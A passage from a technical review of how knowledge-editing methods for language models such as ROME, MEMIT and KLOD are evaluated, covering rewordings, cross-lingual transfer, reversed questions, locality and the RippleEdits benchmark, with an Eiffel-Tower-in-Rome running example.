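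Every editor in the table scored higher on human rewordings than on machine-made ones, which surprised De Cao and colleagues. They suspected that some of their back-translations were flawed, which could explain the difference. If a back-translation changed the meaning of a question, the edited model may have been right to give a different answer. The filter could not remove all such back-translations, because the unedited model can give the same answer to two questions that mean different things.

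### Why an edit can fit a single wording

The formula for how much of ROME's edit leaks from the tower to the Louvre also shows how an edit can weaken under rewording. If a reworded prompt produces a key k̃ that differs slightly from the stored key k, the edited layer adds only a fraction of the intended change:

α = (kᵀC⁻¹k̃) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

An editor therefore needs α near 1 for every way of mentioning the tower and near 0 for every other subject.

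Some rewordings test an edit much harder than others. Words after the name don't affect the key, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" produce the same key. If the model completes only one of them with "Rome", the difference arises later in the network. "Which city do you visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" puts seven words before the name, which changes the key.

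ROME averages its key over random prefixes to help the edit hold when other text comes before the tower's name. Features specific to one prefix tend to cancel out in the average, while features of the tower remain. The averaged text is all in English and contains the tower's name, so averaging helps less when a prompt is in another language or leaves the name out.

GRACE is an extreme case of fitting one wording, because it applies a stored answer only when the model's internal state is within a set radius of its state for the edited question. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured its efficacy on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters at 98.2% on the original wording but only 34.9% on rewordings. WISE, which also leaves the original weights unchanged, scored 98.6% on the original wording and 89.8% on rewordings. *CRANE* (2026) found the same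 weakness in GRACE on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, where a different photograph of the same subject was enough to bypass the stored edit. Fine-tuning scored between 78% and 97% across five increasingly demanding kinds of question, with 100 questions of each kind.

### From a statement to an instructed question

Editors like ROME usually receive the new fact as a statement, but chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. In the earlier zsRE results, ROME edits made in question form often failed on unfinished sentences. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite change, from statement to question.

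Liu and colleagues, who developed the editor RoSE, edited several facts about the same subject at once, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. These edits conflict in MEMIT because the key depends on the subject and is the same for each fact. A variant, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value vector that makes the model give all the new facts correctly. After the edits, they tested the model with 2,000 queries. A second language model rewrote the statements as questions, and Liu and colleagues placed each question in a template with instructions to answer in a few words without explaining.

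| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Instructed question | Reworded instructed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | not reported | not reported | 26.0 | 38.7 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 99.2 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 52.8 |
| RoSE | 98.9 | 60.6 | 86.7 | 63.8 |

Rewording a statement without changing its form lowered MEMIT-Merge's score by about 44 points. This is larger than the drop Liu and colleagues stress, from 99.2 to 75.5, when a statement becomes an instructed question. The edits were therefore fragile even when tested with statements. On reworded instructed questions, MEMIT-Merge scored only 14 points higher than the unedited model.

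Their explanation compares two distances. The tolerance radius R is how far random noise can move the stored value before the model stops reliably giving the new answer. The deviation D is how far a change of wording moves the edit's contribution:

D = ‖ΔW(k̃ − k)‖

Here ΔW is the change to the weights. The edit should hold if D is no larger than R. On Qwen, R averaged about 92.9 for single edits and 23.3 for several edits to one subject, because one vector had to meet several constraints. D averaged about 26.1, slightly above the limit for several edits. The keys changed little between forms (their cosine similarity was 0.88 to 0.92), but the C⁻¹ in the update magnifies differences in directions that are rare among keys.

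RoSE replaces C with the identity matrix, which reduced D to about 17.4. On Llama 3.1, the same replacement reduced D only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above R, which was about 1.7, so it doesn't solve the problem alone. RoSE also fits each new value to eight hand-written templates in different linguistic forms. Like KnowledgeEditor's training on rewordings, this makes the edit less dependent on one sentence.

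A harder test used facts from long conversations. Even on questions that needed only one fact, MEMIT-Merge raised Qwen's score for word overlap with the right answer from 12.9 to 17.2, and RoSE raised it to 22.3.

The failure concerns several edits to one subject. For single edits, Liu and colleagues infer from the large radius that instructed questions should cause little trouble, because they argue that the edited model tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up. That reason is not reassuring, since a model that indiscriminately associates the tower with "Rome" would pass almost any rewording.

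### Another language

If a model stored the tower's location independently of language, an English edit would also change its answers in German and Hindi. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3.1 8B in English and tested it with translated versions of zsRE and CounterFact. The score compares only the new answer with the old one, as CounterFact's own efficacy score does. For AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the results were:

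| Language of the test | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 97.0 |
| German | 89.6 |
| Hindi | 58.7 |
| Chinese | 57.9 |
| Urdu | 54.1 |

The three lowest scores are close to the 50% expected by chance, so they may reflect very little transfer. The other editors' results are less informative because their edits often failed in English, where MEMIT scored only 5.2. ROME scored 50.8 in English and 72.6 in German, so a higher score in the second language does not necessarily mean that a successful edit carried over.

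Verma and colleagues also calculated α between languages, taking k from the English prompt and k̃ from its translation. For German, α peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, but for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. A Hindi prompt about the tower would therefore receive less than 8% of the change that the English prompt receives.

A larger α would not be enough. Let r₁ be the change that makes the English prompt produce "Rome", and r₂ the change that the Hindi prompt needs. The English edit provides αr₁, leaving a gap of r₂ − αr₁. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part parallel to r₁ and a part perpendicular to it. They found that the perpendicular part, which no value of α can provide, accounted for most of the gap.

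A Chinese-English test also found that edits worked better in the language they were made in. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, wrote 1,010 false facts in Chinese, many of them about Chinese history and literature, and then made English versions. They measured the share of answer tokens that the model got right. After 1,000 Chinese edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B scored 63.2% in Chinese and 19.6% in English. After the English versions of those edits, it scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese.

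The 44.4% is probably not evidence of partial transfer. Hu and colleagues gave no scores for the unedited model, but the scores for PMET, another editor in their comparison, are a rough substitute. With PMET, the model scored about 20% in English and 42% to 43% in Chinese whichever language the edits used, so those edits apparently had no effect. MEMIT's scores in the unedited language are almost the same as these.

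Their separate transfer score can also be misleading. It matches the lower of the two languages' scores divided by the higher, so an editor that does equally badly in both languages gets close to 100%. After Chinese edits, AlphaEdit on Qwen2-7B scored 16.9% in Chinese and 17.0% in English, but its transfer score was 99.4%.

Making each edit in both languages worked better with MEMIT on Llama 3. The model scored 63.2% in Chinese and 72.7% in English, close to the results of editing in each language alone. The combined weight change was nearly the sum of the two separate changes, which were almost at right angles, so MEMIT had in effect made two edits.

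### From object to subject

A model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer a question about B with A, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in one direction. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, BAKE, to measure this limitation across nine editing methods.

One of BAKE's edits makes Paris the capital of England. The edited model should answer "What is the capital of England?" with "Paris" and say yes when asked whether England's capital is Paris. An edit that places a tower in Rome is less suitable for an open question, because "Which landmark is in Rome?" has many right answers. For relations like that one, BAKE has only yes-or-no questions.

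Xu and colleagues kept only edits for which the unedited model knew the original reverse fact, here that England's capital is London. Every model therefore started with a score of zero on both kinds of reversed question. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable one. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on relations with a single reverse answer:

| Editor | Efficacy | Rewordings | Reversed question | Reversed yes-or-no question |
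|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 90.0 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 92.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 92.8 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 91.4 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| WISE | 98.6 | 89.8 | 4.1 | 41.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 93.5 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

A paraphrase score above 90% is thus almost no evidence of how well the model answers the reversed question. The yes-or-no scores are higher, but those questions name both Paris and England, and the right answer is always "yes". Part of the score could come from edits that make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

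For most editors, the average probability of "Paris" as the answer to "What is the capital of England?" stayed the same or fell after the edit. The test might seem unfair because the edit doesn't remove London as England's capital, but if competition from London were the whole problem, "Paris" should still have become more probable. ROME's design suggests that it didn't because the edit responds to the key for Paris, and the question never mentions Paris.

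IKE, which puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, did much better because the model has the statement in its context when it answers. It still failed on about half of the reversed questions, mostly by giving the original answer. Giving such examples to models edited with ROME or MEMIT also raised their scores on reversed questions, but not to IKE's level.

The reversal failure may depend on how a model learned its facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on artificial networks of related facts, in which edits carried over to the reverse. Those networks are much simpler than the web text used to train Llama. Changing the architecture may not be enough to fix the failure. Diffusion language models can fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion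 Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit tied to one side of a statement can still fail when the model is queried from the other. The editor it proposes installs keys for both sides.

### What a paraphrase score covers

Most tests use very few rewordings. CounterFact and BAKE records have two each, and the zsRE records that Meng and colleagues used have one. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses three, written by a language model. An edit that worked for only half of all possible wordings would still pass two independent rewordings a quarter of the time. Averaging over thousands of records gives a precise score for an editor, but it doesn't make the result for any one fact much more certain.

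Adding records to a test set doesn't make its rewordings more varied. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write the rewordings for *CLM-Bench*, and told it to avoid questions and keep the same subject. In their sample record, "The main economic form in medieval Europe was" becomes "The main mode of production in medieval Europe was". An edited model could pass by recognizing the subject and the general structure of the sentence.

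Tests with negated sentences support that suspicion. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits by negating the edited statement, the test question, both or neither. Scores barely changed even when the edit and the question had opposite meanings. In the tower example, the edited model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is not located in the city of" with "Rome". An unedited model might make the same mistake with "Paris", so this doesn't prove that editing caused the problem, but it does show that a model can give a correct completion without taking the sentence's meaning into account.

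A high paraphrase score supports only the claim that, on average, the editor's new answers carry over to prompts that are in the same language, name the same subject and resemble the edited sentence. On CounterFact, a high score supports an even weaker claim, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. An editor needs separate tests for instructed questions, other languages and reversed questions, with the unedited model's scores for comparison.

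## Whether an edit leaves other facts alone

A paraphrase score means little without a check on what else the edit changed. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines locality as the agreement between the edited and the unedited model on inputs outside the edit's scope. There is no end to such inputs, so testers choose a range in advance. For the tower, the main choices are:

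| Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|
| Random fact | "Who founded Microsoft?" |
| Similar subject | "In which city is the Louvre?" |
| Same subject, different relation | "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" |
| General ability | Multiple-choice questions about everyday physics |

*UniEdit* (2025) also checks facts about the new answer, such as the population of Rome.

The choice of test questions can change the result. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), Llama 3 performed much the same after editing as before with most methods on MMLU, a general exam for language models. Locality questions written for the edits showed clearer differences between the same methods.

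### Why random facts are weak evidence

zsRE uses random facts, and its locality score barely distinguishes editors that differ widely on neighbourhood prompts. Meng and colleagues tested these editors on GPT-2 XL with both datasets:

| Editor | zsRE: random questions answered correctly | CounterFact: neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 23.4 | 70.3 |
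| KnowledgeEditor | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

The zsRE scores span 1.7 points, and the neighbourhood scores span 44.5. KnowledgeEditor has the highest score in one column and the lowest in the other. The comparison is imperfect because the edits also differ. CounterFact inserts false answers, which may require larger changes to the model than zsRE's true ones.

The random questions are mostly unrelated to the edit, and their grading hides damage because a change to an answer that was already wrong doesn't count. If an edit changed one answer in ten, the score would fall from 24.2 to about 21.8, while a score that counted unchanged answers would fall from 100 to 90.

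### Three meanings of locality

Papers use the word locality for at least three different requirements. The zsRE score above asks whether the answer is correct. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* asks whether the model still gives the answer it gave before the edit, right or wrong. As a formula, this is the average over the test questions x of

1[ f_edited(x) = f_original(x) ]

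The strictest requirement is that the whole output distribution stays the same, including the probabilities of words the model doesn't choose. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

P(w) is the unedited model's probability for the next word w, P\*(w) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

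*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates locality with the capital of France, which should be Paris before and after an unrelated edit. In that example the correct answer and the old answer are the same. They come apart when the unedited model is wrong or unsure. Suppose a model knows only three words, and an edit to the Eiffel Tower has these invented effects on three museums that are all in Paris:

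| Museum | Before: Paris / Lyon / Rome | After: Paris / Lyon / Rome | Correct? | Same answer? | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre | 90 / 5 / 5% | 50 / 5 / 45% | yes | yes | 0.42 |
| Musée Rodin | 45 / 50 / 5% | 50 / 45 / 5% | yes | no | 0.005 |
| Musée Marmottan | 30 / 60 / 10% | 30 / 60 / 10% | no | yes | 0 |

For the Louvre, the divergence (with natural logarithms) is

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.05) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.45) ≈ 0.53 + 0 − 0.11 = 0.42

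The Louvre passes both tests of the answer, although the edit almost made the model place it in Rome. The Musée Rodin fails the test for an unchanged answer because a small shift happened to correct an error. The Musée Marmottan counts as wrong, although the edit had no effect on it. CounterFact's neighbourhood score would pass all three because it only compares Paris with Rome.

Agreement with the model's answer before the edit is the closest measure of whether the edit leaves other facts alone. A count of correct answers measures this only when compared with the unedited model's score. The divergence between the output distributions before and after the edit detects cases like the Louvre, where the edit almost changes the answer. However, it has no natural threshold for passing, and the distribution may change without affecting any answer that users see.

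### Mentioning the edited fact first

A neighbourhood prompt about the Louvre doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, although people often discuss the two together. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounterFact+, a harder version of CounterFact that puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The Louvre prompt becomes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is located in the city of", and the right answer is still Paris.

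In one example, researchers looking for what they call "loud facts" used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" became more likely.

These are the neighbourhood scores after single edits, in per cent:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL: plain prompt | GPT-2 XL: edited statement first | GPT-J: plain prompt | GPT-J: edited statement first |
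|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The added sentence causes errors even in an unedited model, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent words. The fair measure of an edit's damage is therefore how far the edited model falls below the unedited one on the same prompts. On GPT-J, adding the sentence widens that gap from 4 points to 30 for ROME, from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, and from 4 to 9 for constrained fine-tuning. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the old answer led by an average of 4 points on plain prompts, but the new answer led by 38 when the sentence came first.

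ROME's design suggests a reason. The edit changes what the layer outputs for the tower's key, so it affects a prompt that doesn't name the tower only as far as the prompt's keys resemble that one. When the name appears earlier in the text, the edited layer outputs the full new value there, and every later token can use it. The editor chose that value to make "Rome" likely, and nothing in the procedure limits its effect to sentences about the tower.

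Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence on these prompts. On GPT-J, adding the statement raised it about fivefold for ROME, elevenfold for MEMIT and 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The ratios are more trustworthy than the values. ROME's published divergence is 0.000018, but editing changed the average gap in probability between the old and new answers by 23 percentage points, which requires a divergence of at least 0.026. The published values may be averages over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of sums.

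It is unclear whether larger models are less affected. When the statement came first, ROME's score rose from 14 on GPT-2 XL to 33 on GPT-J, but the unedited GPT-J also scored higher than the unedited GPT-2 XL. The tests don't cover dialogue or several edits at once.

### Other facts about the same subject

An edit that moves the tower to Rome shouldn't change its height or its builder. In an example from *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), an edit that makes Lionel Messi a basketball player should leave his nationality the same. Editors like ROME put such facts at particular risk because every prompt that names the tower triggers the edited key and retrieves the new value, which may not preserve the other facts about it.

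Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, built a dataset called FINE-KED to test this. Each edit comes with facts that share its subject but have a different relation and object. They also ran the editors on CounterFact, so the two kinds of bystander can be compared on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Editor | Other facts about the same subject | Same relation, other subjects |
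|---|---|---|
| No edit | 80.9 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 7.0 |
| MEND | 65.2 | 36.0 |
| ROME | 53.0 | 77.3 |
| MEMIT | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 65.6 | 78.5 |
| DiKE | 70.6 | 82.8 |

Fine-tuning lost nearly 79 points on other subjects and 18 on the same subject. ROME showed the opposite pattern, losing about 9 points on other subjects and 28 on the same subject. The columns come from different edits and possibly different scoring rules, so small differences between them mean little, but scoring is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. It shows that ROME's good neighbourhood scores are weak evidence that the model's other knowledge about the tower is intact.

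Zhang and colleagues sorted the facts about the same subject into three levels by how closely their relation resembled the edited one. They expected facts with the most similar relations to be the hardest to preserve, and this was true for ROME and fine-tuning on Llama 3. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did worst on the middle level, which includes places of birth and death, and scored 8 to 9 points higher on the level expected to be hardest.

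One remedy is to protect other facts about the subject explicitly during the edit. This raised ROME's score from 53.0 to 62.3 and MEMIT's from 61.5 to 66.3, but someone has to supply those facts for every edit. DiKE, the group's own editor, instead trains a small network once to split the model's internal state for a subject into a part related to the edited fact and a part that holds the rest. It then shrinks MEMIT's update Δ wherever the update would disturb the second part:

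Ŵ = W + (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹Δ

W₃ is the matrix that extracts the unrelated part from the subject's state, and I is the identity matrix. The update passes through in full along any direction that W₃ maps to zero, but only 1/(9 + 1), or a tenth, of it remains along a direction that W₃ scales by 3. DiKE kept the most same-subject facts of any editor in the table, though 10 points fewer than the unedited model.

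These tests need carefully chosen facts, because an edit should sometimes change other facts about its subject. *UniEdit* defines subject specificity as unchanged answers for every other relation of the edited subject, which would wrongly include the tower's country.

The same label can also mean different things. In UniEdit, "relation specificity" covers other subjects with the same relation, while in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) it covers other attributes of the same subject.

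### Facts that are close only inside the model

ROME's edits also affect any fact with a similar key. A person can guess that an edit might change facts about the Louvre, but other changes may be harder to predict because two facts with no obvious connection may have similar keys.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, looked for such facts in GPT-2 XL. (Their "ripple effect" means unwanted damage, not the changes that should follow from an edit.) They took about 30,000 triples from Wikidata and linked them in two ways: by shared entities, as in an ordinary knowledge graph, and by the similarity of the model's own representations. After editing, they measured the perplexity of each true statement,

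PPL = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where t is the number of tokens. A rise means that the model finds the statement less likely.

Distance in the knowledge graph did not reliably predict the damage, though similarity inside the model predicted it better in some runs. After 200 edits with MEMIT to closely connected facts, perplexity rose by 1.18 on average for the most similar statements, rose by 0.31 one step further away, and fell by 0.80 for unlinked statements. With ROME, 200 such edits damaged the model so badly that closeness no longer mattered, and perplexity rose by 204 for the most similar statements and by 231 for the unlinked ones.

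Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by re-editing the few facts whose perplexity had changed most. They report a 55% reduction in side effects compared with the best existing editor, but the gain is much smaller in some of their detailed results. After 200 scattered edits, the average rise for the most similar statements was 1.42 with the repair and 1.54 with MEMIT. These results all come from a single 2019 model, and a higher perplexity doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

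### The trade-off with generalization

An unedited model has perfect locality and no edits. Any editor gives up some of the first to gain the second, and how much it gives up depends on how the model represents the prompts. Suppose a prompt's answer flips to "Rome" once it receives a push of 1, and an edit of strength s pushes each prompt by s times its overlap with the edited prompt:

| Prompt | Overlap | Strength at which the answer flips |
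|---|---|---|
| A close rewording about the tower | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| The Louvre | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| A distant rewording about the tower | 0.15 | 6.7 |

An edit of strength 3 changes the model's answer to the close rewording but not its answer about the Louvre, while any edit strong enough to change the distant rewording also changes the Louvre answer. A broader update changes more rewordings and more facts that should stay the same, but this trade-off applies only where the model represents some of those facts as closer to the edit than some rewordings. A better editor can separate rewordings from other facts more effectively, as ROME did on CounterFact compared with fine-tuning.

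This also means that an editor can look safe because its edits hardly spread. Constrained fine-tuning scored highest on CounterFact+ with GPT-J, at 54% against ROME's 33%. In tests by Meng and colleagues on the same model, edits made with constrained fine-tuning carried over to 48% of rewordings, compared with 99% for ROME. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also note that constrained fine-tuning does worse than ROME and MEMIT on rewordings.

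*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found no noticeable correlation between an editor's efficacy and its locality. It rated locality unsatisfactory for every editor except in-context editing and one version of fine-tuning. Locality scores also varied greatly by model and topic. With in-context editing, Llama 3 kept nearly 80% of the tested facts about places but only about 50% of those about art.

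### KLOD and the rest of the distribution

The strictest definition of locality can also serve as a training goal. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, apply it to fine-tuning, whose usual loss has two weaknesses. It keeps rewarding a higher probability for "Rome" even when the model is already nearly certain, and it doesn't control what happens to the probabilities of all other words. Their editor minimizes a loss with three parts:

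L = L_odds + 0.6 L_nt + 1.2 L_prefix

- L_odds pushes up the new answer until its probability reaches a threshold, normally 85%, and then stops.
- L_nt is the KL divergence between the old and new distributions with the new answer removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.
- L_prefix is the ordinary KL divergence at the earlier words of the edit prompt, where nothing should change.

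If the unedited model gives Paris a probability of 80%, Lyon 16% and Rome 4%, Paris is five times as likely as Lyon. An ideal edit that raises Rome to 85% keeps that ratio, with Paris at 12.5% and Lyon at 2.5%.

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits from each dataset to two models, training on all the edits together in shuffled batches. They measured locality as the share of answer tokens on which the edited and unedited models agree. This is stricter than the neighbourhood score, so the two aren't comparable. LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, the closest rivals, are also fine-tuning editors. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct were:

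| Editor | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: rewordings | CounterFact: locality | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: rewordings | zsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 83.4 | 74.8 | 36.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 |
| OVERTONE | 99.8 | 58.1 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 51.0 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 |

On CounterFact, KLOD kept far more of the old answers than its rivals, but its edits carried over to fewer rewordings. Weaker edits alone don't explain the difference, because when the threshold was raised to almost 100%, KLOD beat both fine-tuning rivals on both measures. Its score on rewordings rose to 62.4 and its locality fell to 19.5. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it beat them on both measures at the normal threshold.

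Most of the benefit on CounterFact comes from L_nt. Removing it lowered locality to 9.2, and removing both KL terms lowered it to 2.0, so stopping at 85% preserves little locality by itself. Both terms apply only to the edit prompts, yet they also protected prompts not used in the edits. On zsRE, locality was still around 60 after 150,000 edits, about twice that of LocFT-BF.

The zsRE results also show that random questions can be useful. After thousands of edits, with agreement as the score, these questions clearly distinguish between editors because the damage has spread beyond related facts.

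A comparison between two answers can miss some of the remaining errors. On CounterFact, KLOD changed about 55% of the locality predictions. In 12% of all locality predictions, the model switched to the new answer of the edit being tested, for example by placing the Louvre in Rome. In another 43%, it switched to something else, possibly including the answers of other edits. On zsRE, almost none of the changes were to the new answer of the edit being tested.

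The locality prompts in CounterFact are about other subjects and don't mention the edited subject first. KLOD's scores on them therefore don't measure how well it preserves the tower's height, or the Louvre's location when the conversation has just mentioned the tower.

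## Whether related facts change too: the RippleEdits tests

Locality tests check facts that an edit should leave unchanged, but an edit should also change some other facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Neither zsRE nor CounterFact tests this systematically. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that does.

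### The facts an edit implies

Cohen and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as a graph K, which is a list of N triples:

K = {(e₁, r₁, o₁), …, (e_N, r_N, o_N)}

Here e is the subject, r the relation and o the object. An edit δ replaces (e, r, o) with (e, r, o\*). Its ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add, change or remove for the graph to describe the world after the edit. The edit's severity is |R(δ)|, the number of triples in that set.

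Moving the tower to Rome changes its country, adds it to Rome's landmarks and removes it from those of Paris, so the edit's severity is at least three. A much more severe edit in the paper moves Rome from Italy to France, which would change the Colosseum's country, the language spoken in the city and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects far fewer facts. Edits to well-known subjects tend to be more severe because a model has learned more about them.

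Some edits add an object instead of replacing one. A person has one date of birth but can have several siblings, so after an edit adds a sibling, the model should list the new one along with those it already listed.

Nobody can list all of R(δ) for a real model, so RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object in the graph. Benchmarks such as MQuAKE test longer chains.

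### Six kinds of question

The paper illustrates its six criteria with a false edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. The last column of the table below gives a similar example for the tower.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer | Parallel for the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | "The siblings of Nicholas Carminowe are" | Prince | Its country becomes Italy |
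| Compositionality I | "The professions of the siblings of Prince are" | Now includes Carminowe's profession | The river in its city becomes the Tiber |
| Compositionality II | "The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are" | Now includes Carminowe | The city of Le Jules Verne, a restaurant inside the tower, becomes Rome |
| Subject aliasing | "The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson are" | Now includes Carminowe | "La Tour Eiffel" is in Rome too |
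| Preservation | "The sibling of Prince which is not Nicholas Carminowe is" | Tyka Nelson | None, because a tower stands in only one city |
| Relation specificity | "The mother of Prince is" | Same as before | Its height stays the same |

Logical generalization relies on rules about relations. "Sibling" is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is Carminowe's. "Location" is transitive:

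(Eiffel Tower, location, Rome) and (Rome, location, Italy) ⇒ (Eiffel Tower, location, Italy)

Both compositionality criteria require a chain of two facts. In compositionality I, the edited fact comes first and a fact about the new object follows, as in "the tower is in Rome, and the Tiber runs through Rome." In compositionality II, the edited fact comes last, as in "Le Jules Verne is in the tower, and the tower is in Rome."

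Preservation and relation specificity check whether an edit damages other facts. Relation specificity resembles the same-subject tests of locality, but it excludes facts that the edit should change, such as the tower's country. Deciding which facts should change is hard even in the paper's own example. Under one of its rules, a person's mother is also their sibling's mother, so the edit should change Prince's mother to Carminowe's, but in the illustration Prince's mother should stay the same.

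### Building the questions from Wikidata

Cohen and colleagues drew their facts from Wikidata in three subsets:

- Recent facts come from entries modified in a period of 250 days after July 2022. The edit inserts the fact as it stands, to imitate updating a model that is out of date.
- Random facts have subjects from ten groups, sorted by how many facts Wikidata holds about them, so obscure subjects are well represented.
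- Popular facts have subjects whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022.

Edits to random and popular facts introduce false statements. Each edit replaces the object with one that occurs elsewhere with the same relation, so France's capital might become London. Models trained on later text may already have learned many of the recent facts, so that subset is less suitable for testing them on new information.

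The benchmark covers 54 relations. For each one, the group wrote a sentence template, a list of other relations that depend on it and a rule for finding each new answer. For instance, if an edit changes someone's mother, their siblings may also change, so the rule looks up the new mother's children. These rules produce the questions on logical generalization. The questions on relation specificity use the subject's other facts, whose relations aren't on the list. For the questions on compositionality, a program combines the edit with facts about the new object or with facts whose object is the edited subject.

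| | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Questions per edit | 26.8 | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Wikidata facts about the subject | 31.7 | 13.3 | 115.2 |

The subsets add up to 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. The number of questions varies widely by criterion. Recent edits have 26.8 questions each on average, 11.7 of which test Compositionality I, while preservation has about one question for every two edits in each subset.

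In a manual check of 200 questions, 98.5% were grammatical and all were sound, meaning only that the subject and object were of the right type for the relation. For example, no question gave a city as someone's sibling. The check didn't establish that each answer followed from the edit.

### The filter on edits and questions

Before scoring an editor, Cohen and colleagues discard every edit that failed. If the model still places the tower in Paris, its answer about the country can't show whether the edit had ripple effects. They also discard questions that rely on facts the model couldn't recall before the edit. If an edit gives someone a new mother, they ask about the person's siblings only if the model could already name that woman's children. A wrong answer is then more likely to result from the edit than from a gap in the model's knowledge.

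The filter removes a large share of the data. For GPT-2 XL, an average of 853 of the 2,000 recent edits remained, with 29% of their questions. Popular facts kept a larger share of their questions, from 71% for GPT-2 XL to 94% for GPT-3.

### Scores after weight edits

The researchers tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and some of these editors on GPT-J, LLaMA (7 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). The edited model writes up to 20 tokens, and its answer passes if they include any accepted name for the right object. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%.

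Those averages conceal large differences between the criteria. The scores for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, in per cent, were:

| Criterion | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21.8 | 58.4 | 6.7 |
| Compositionality I | 30.3 | 30.5 | 45.2 |
| Compositionality II | 46.2 | 49.8 | 21.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 56.8 | 36.2 | 24.3 |
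| Average | 58.0 | 49.1 | 49.6 |

The averages for random and popular facts are almost equal, but the scores on individual criteria are very different. On popular facts, perfect scores for subject aliasing and preservation raise the average to 49.6, while the other four criteria average 24.4.

Scores on subject aliasing were at least 86.8 in every setting Cohen and colleagues tested. This test is close to a paraphrase test, since only the subject's name changes, so the high scores are consistent with the high paraphrase scores on CounterFact. The aliasing scores are weak evidence that an edit also changes the facts that follow from it.

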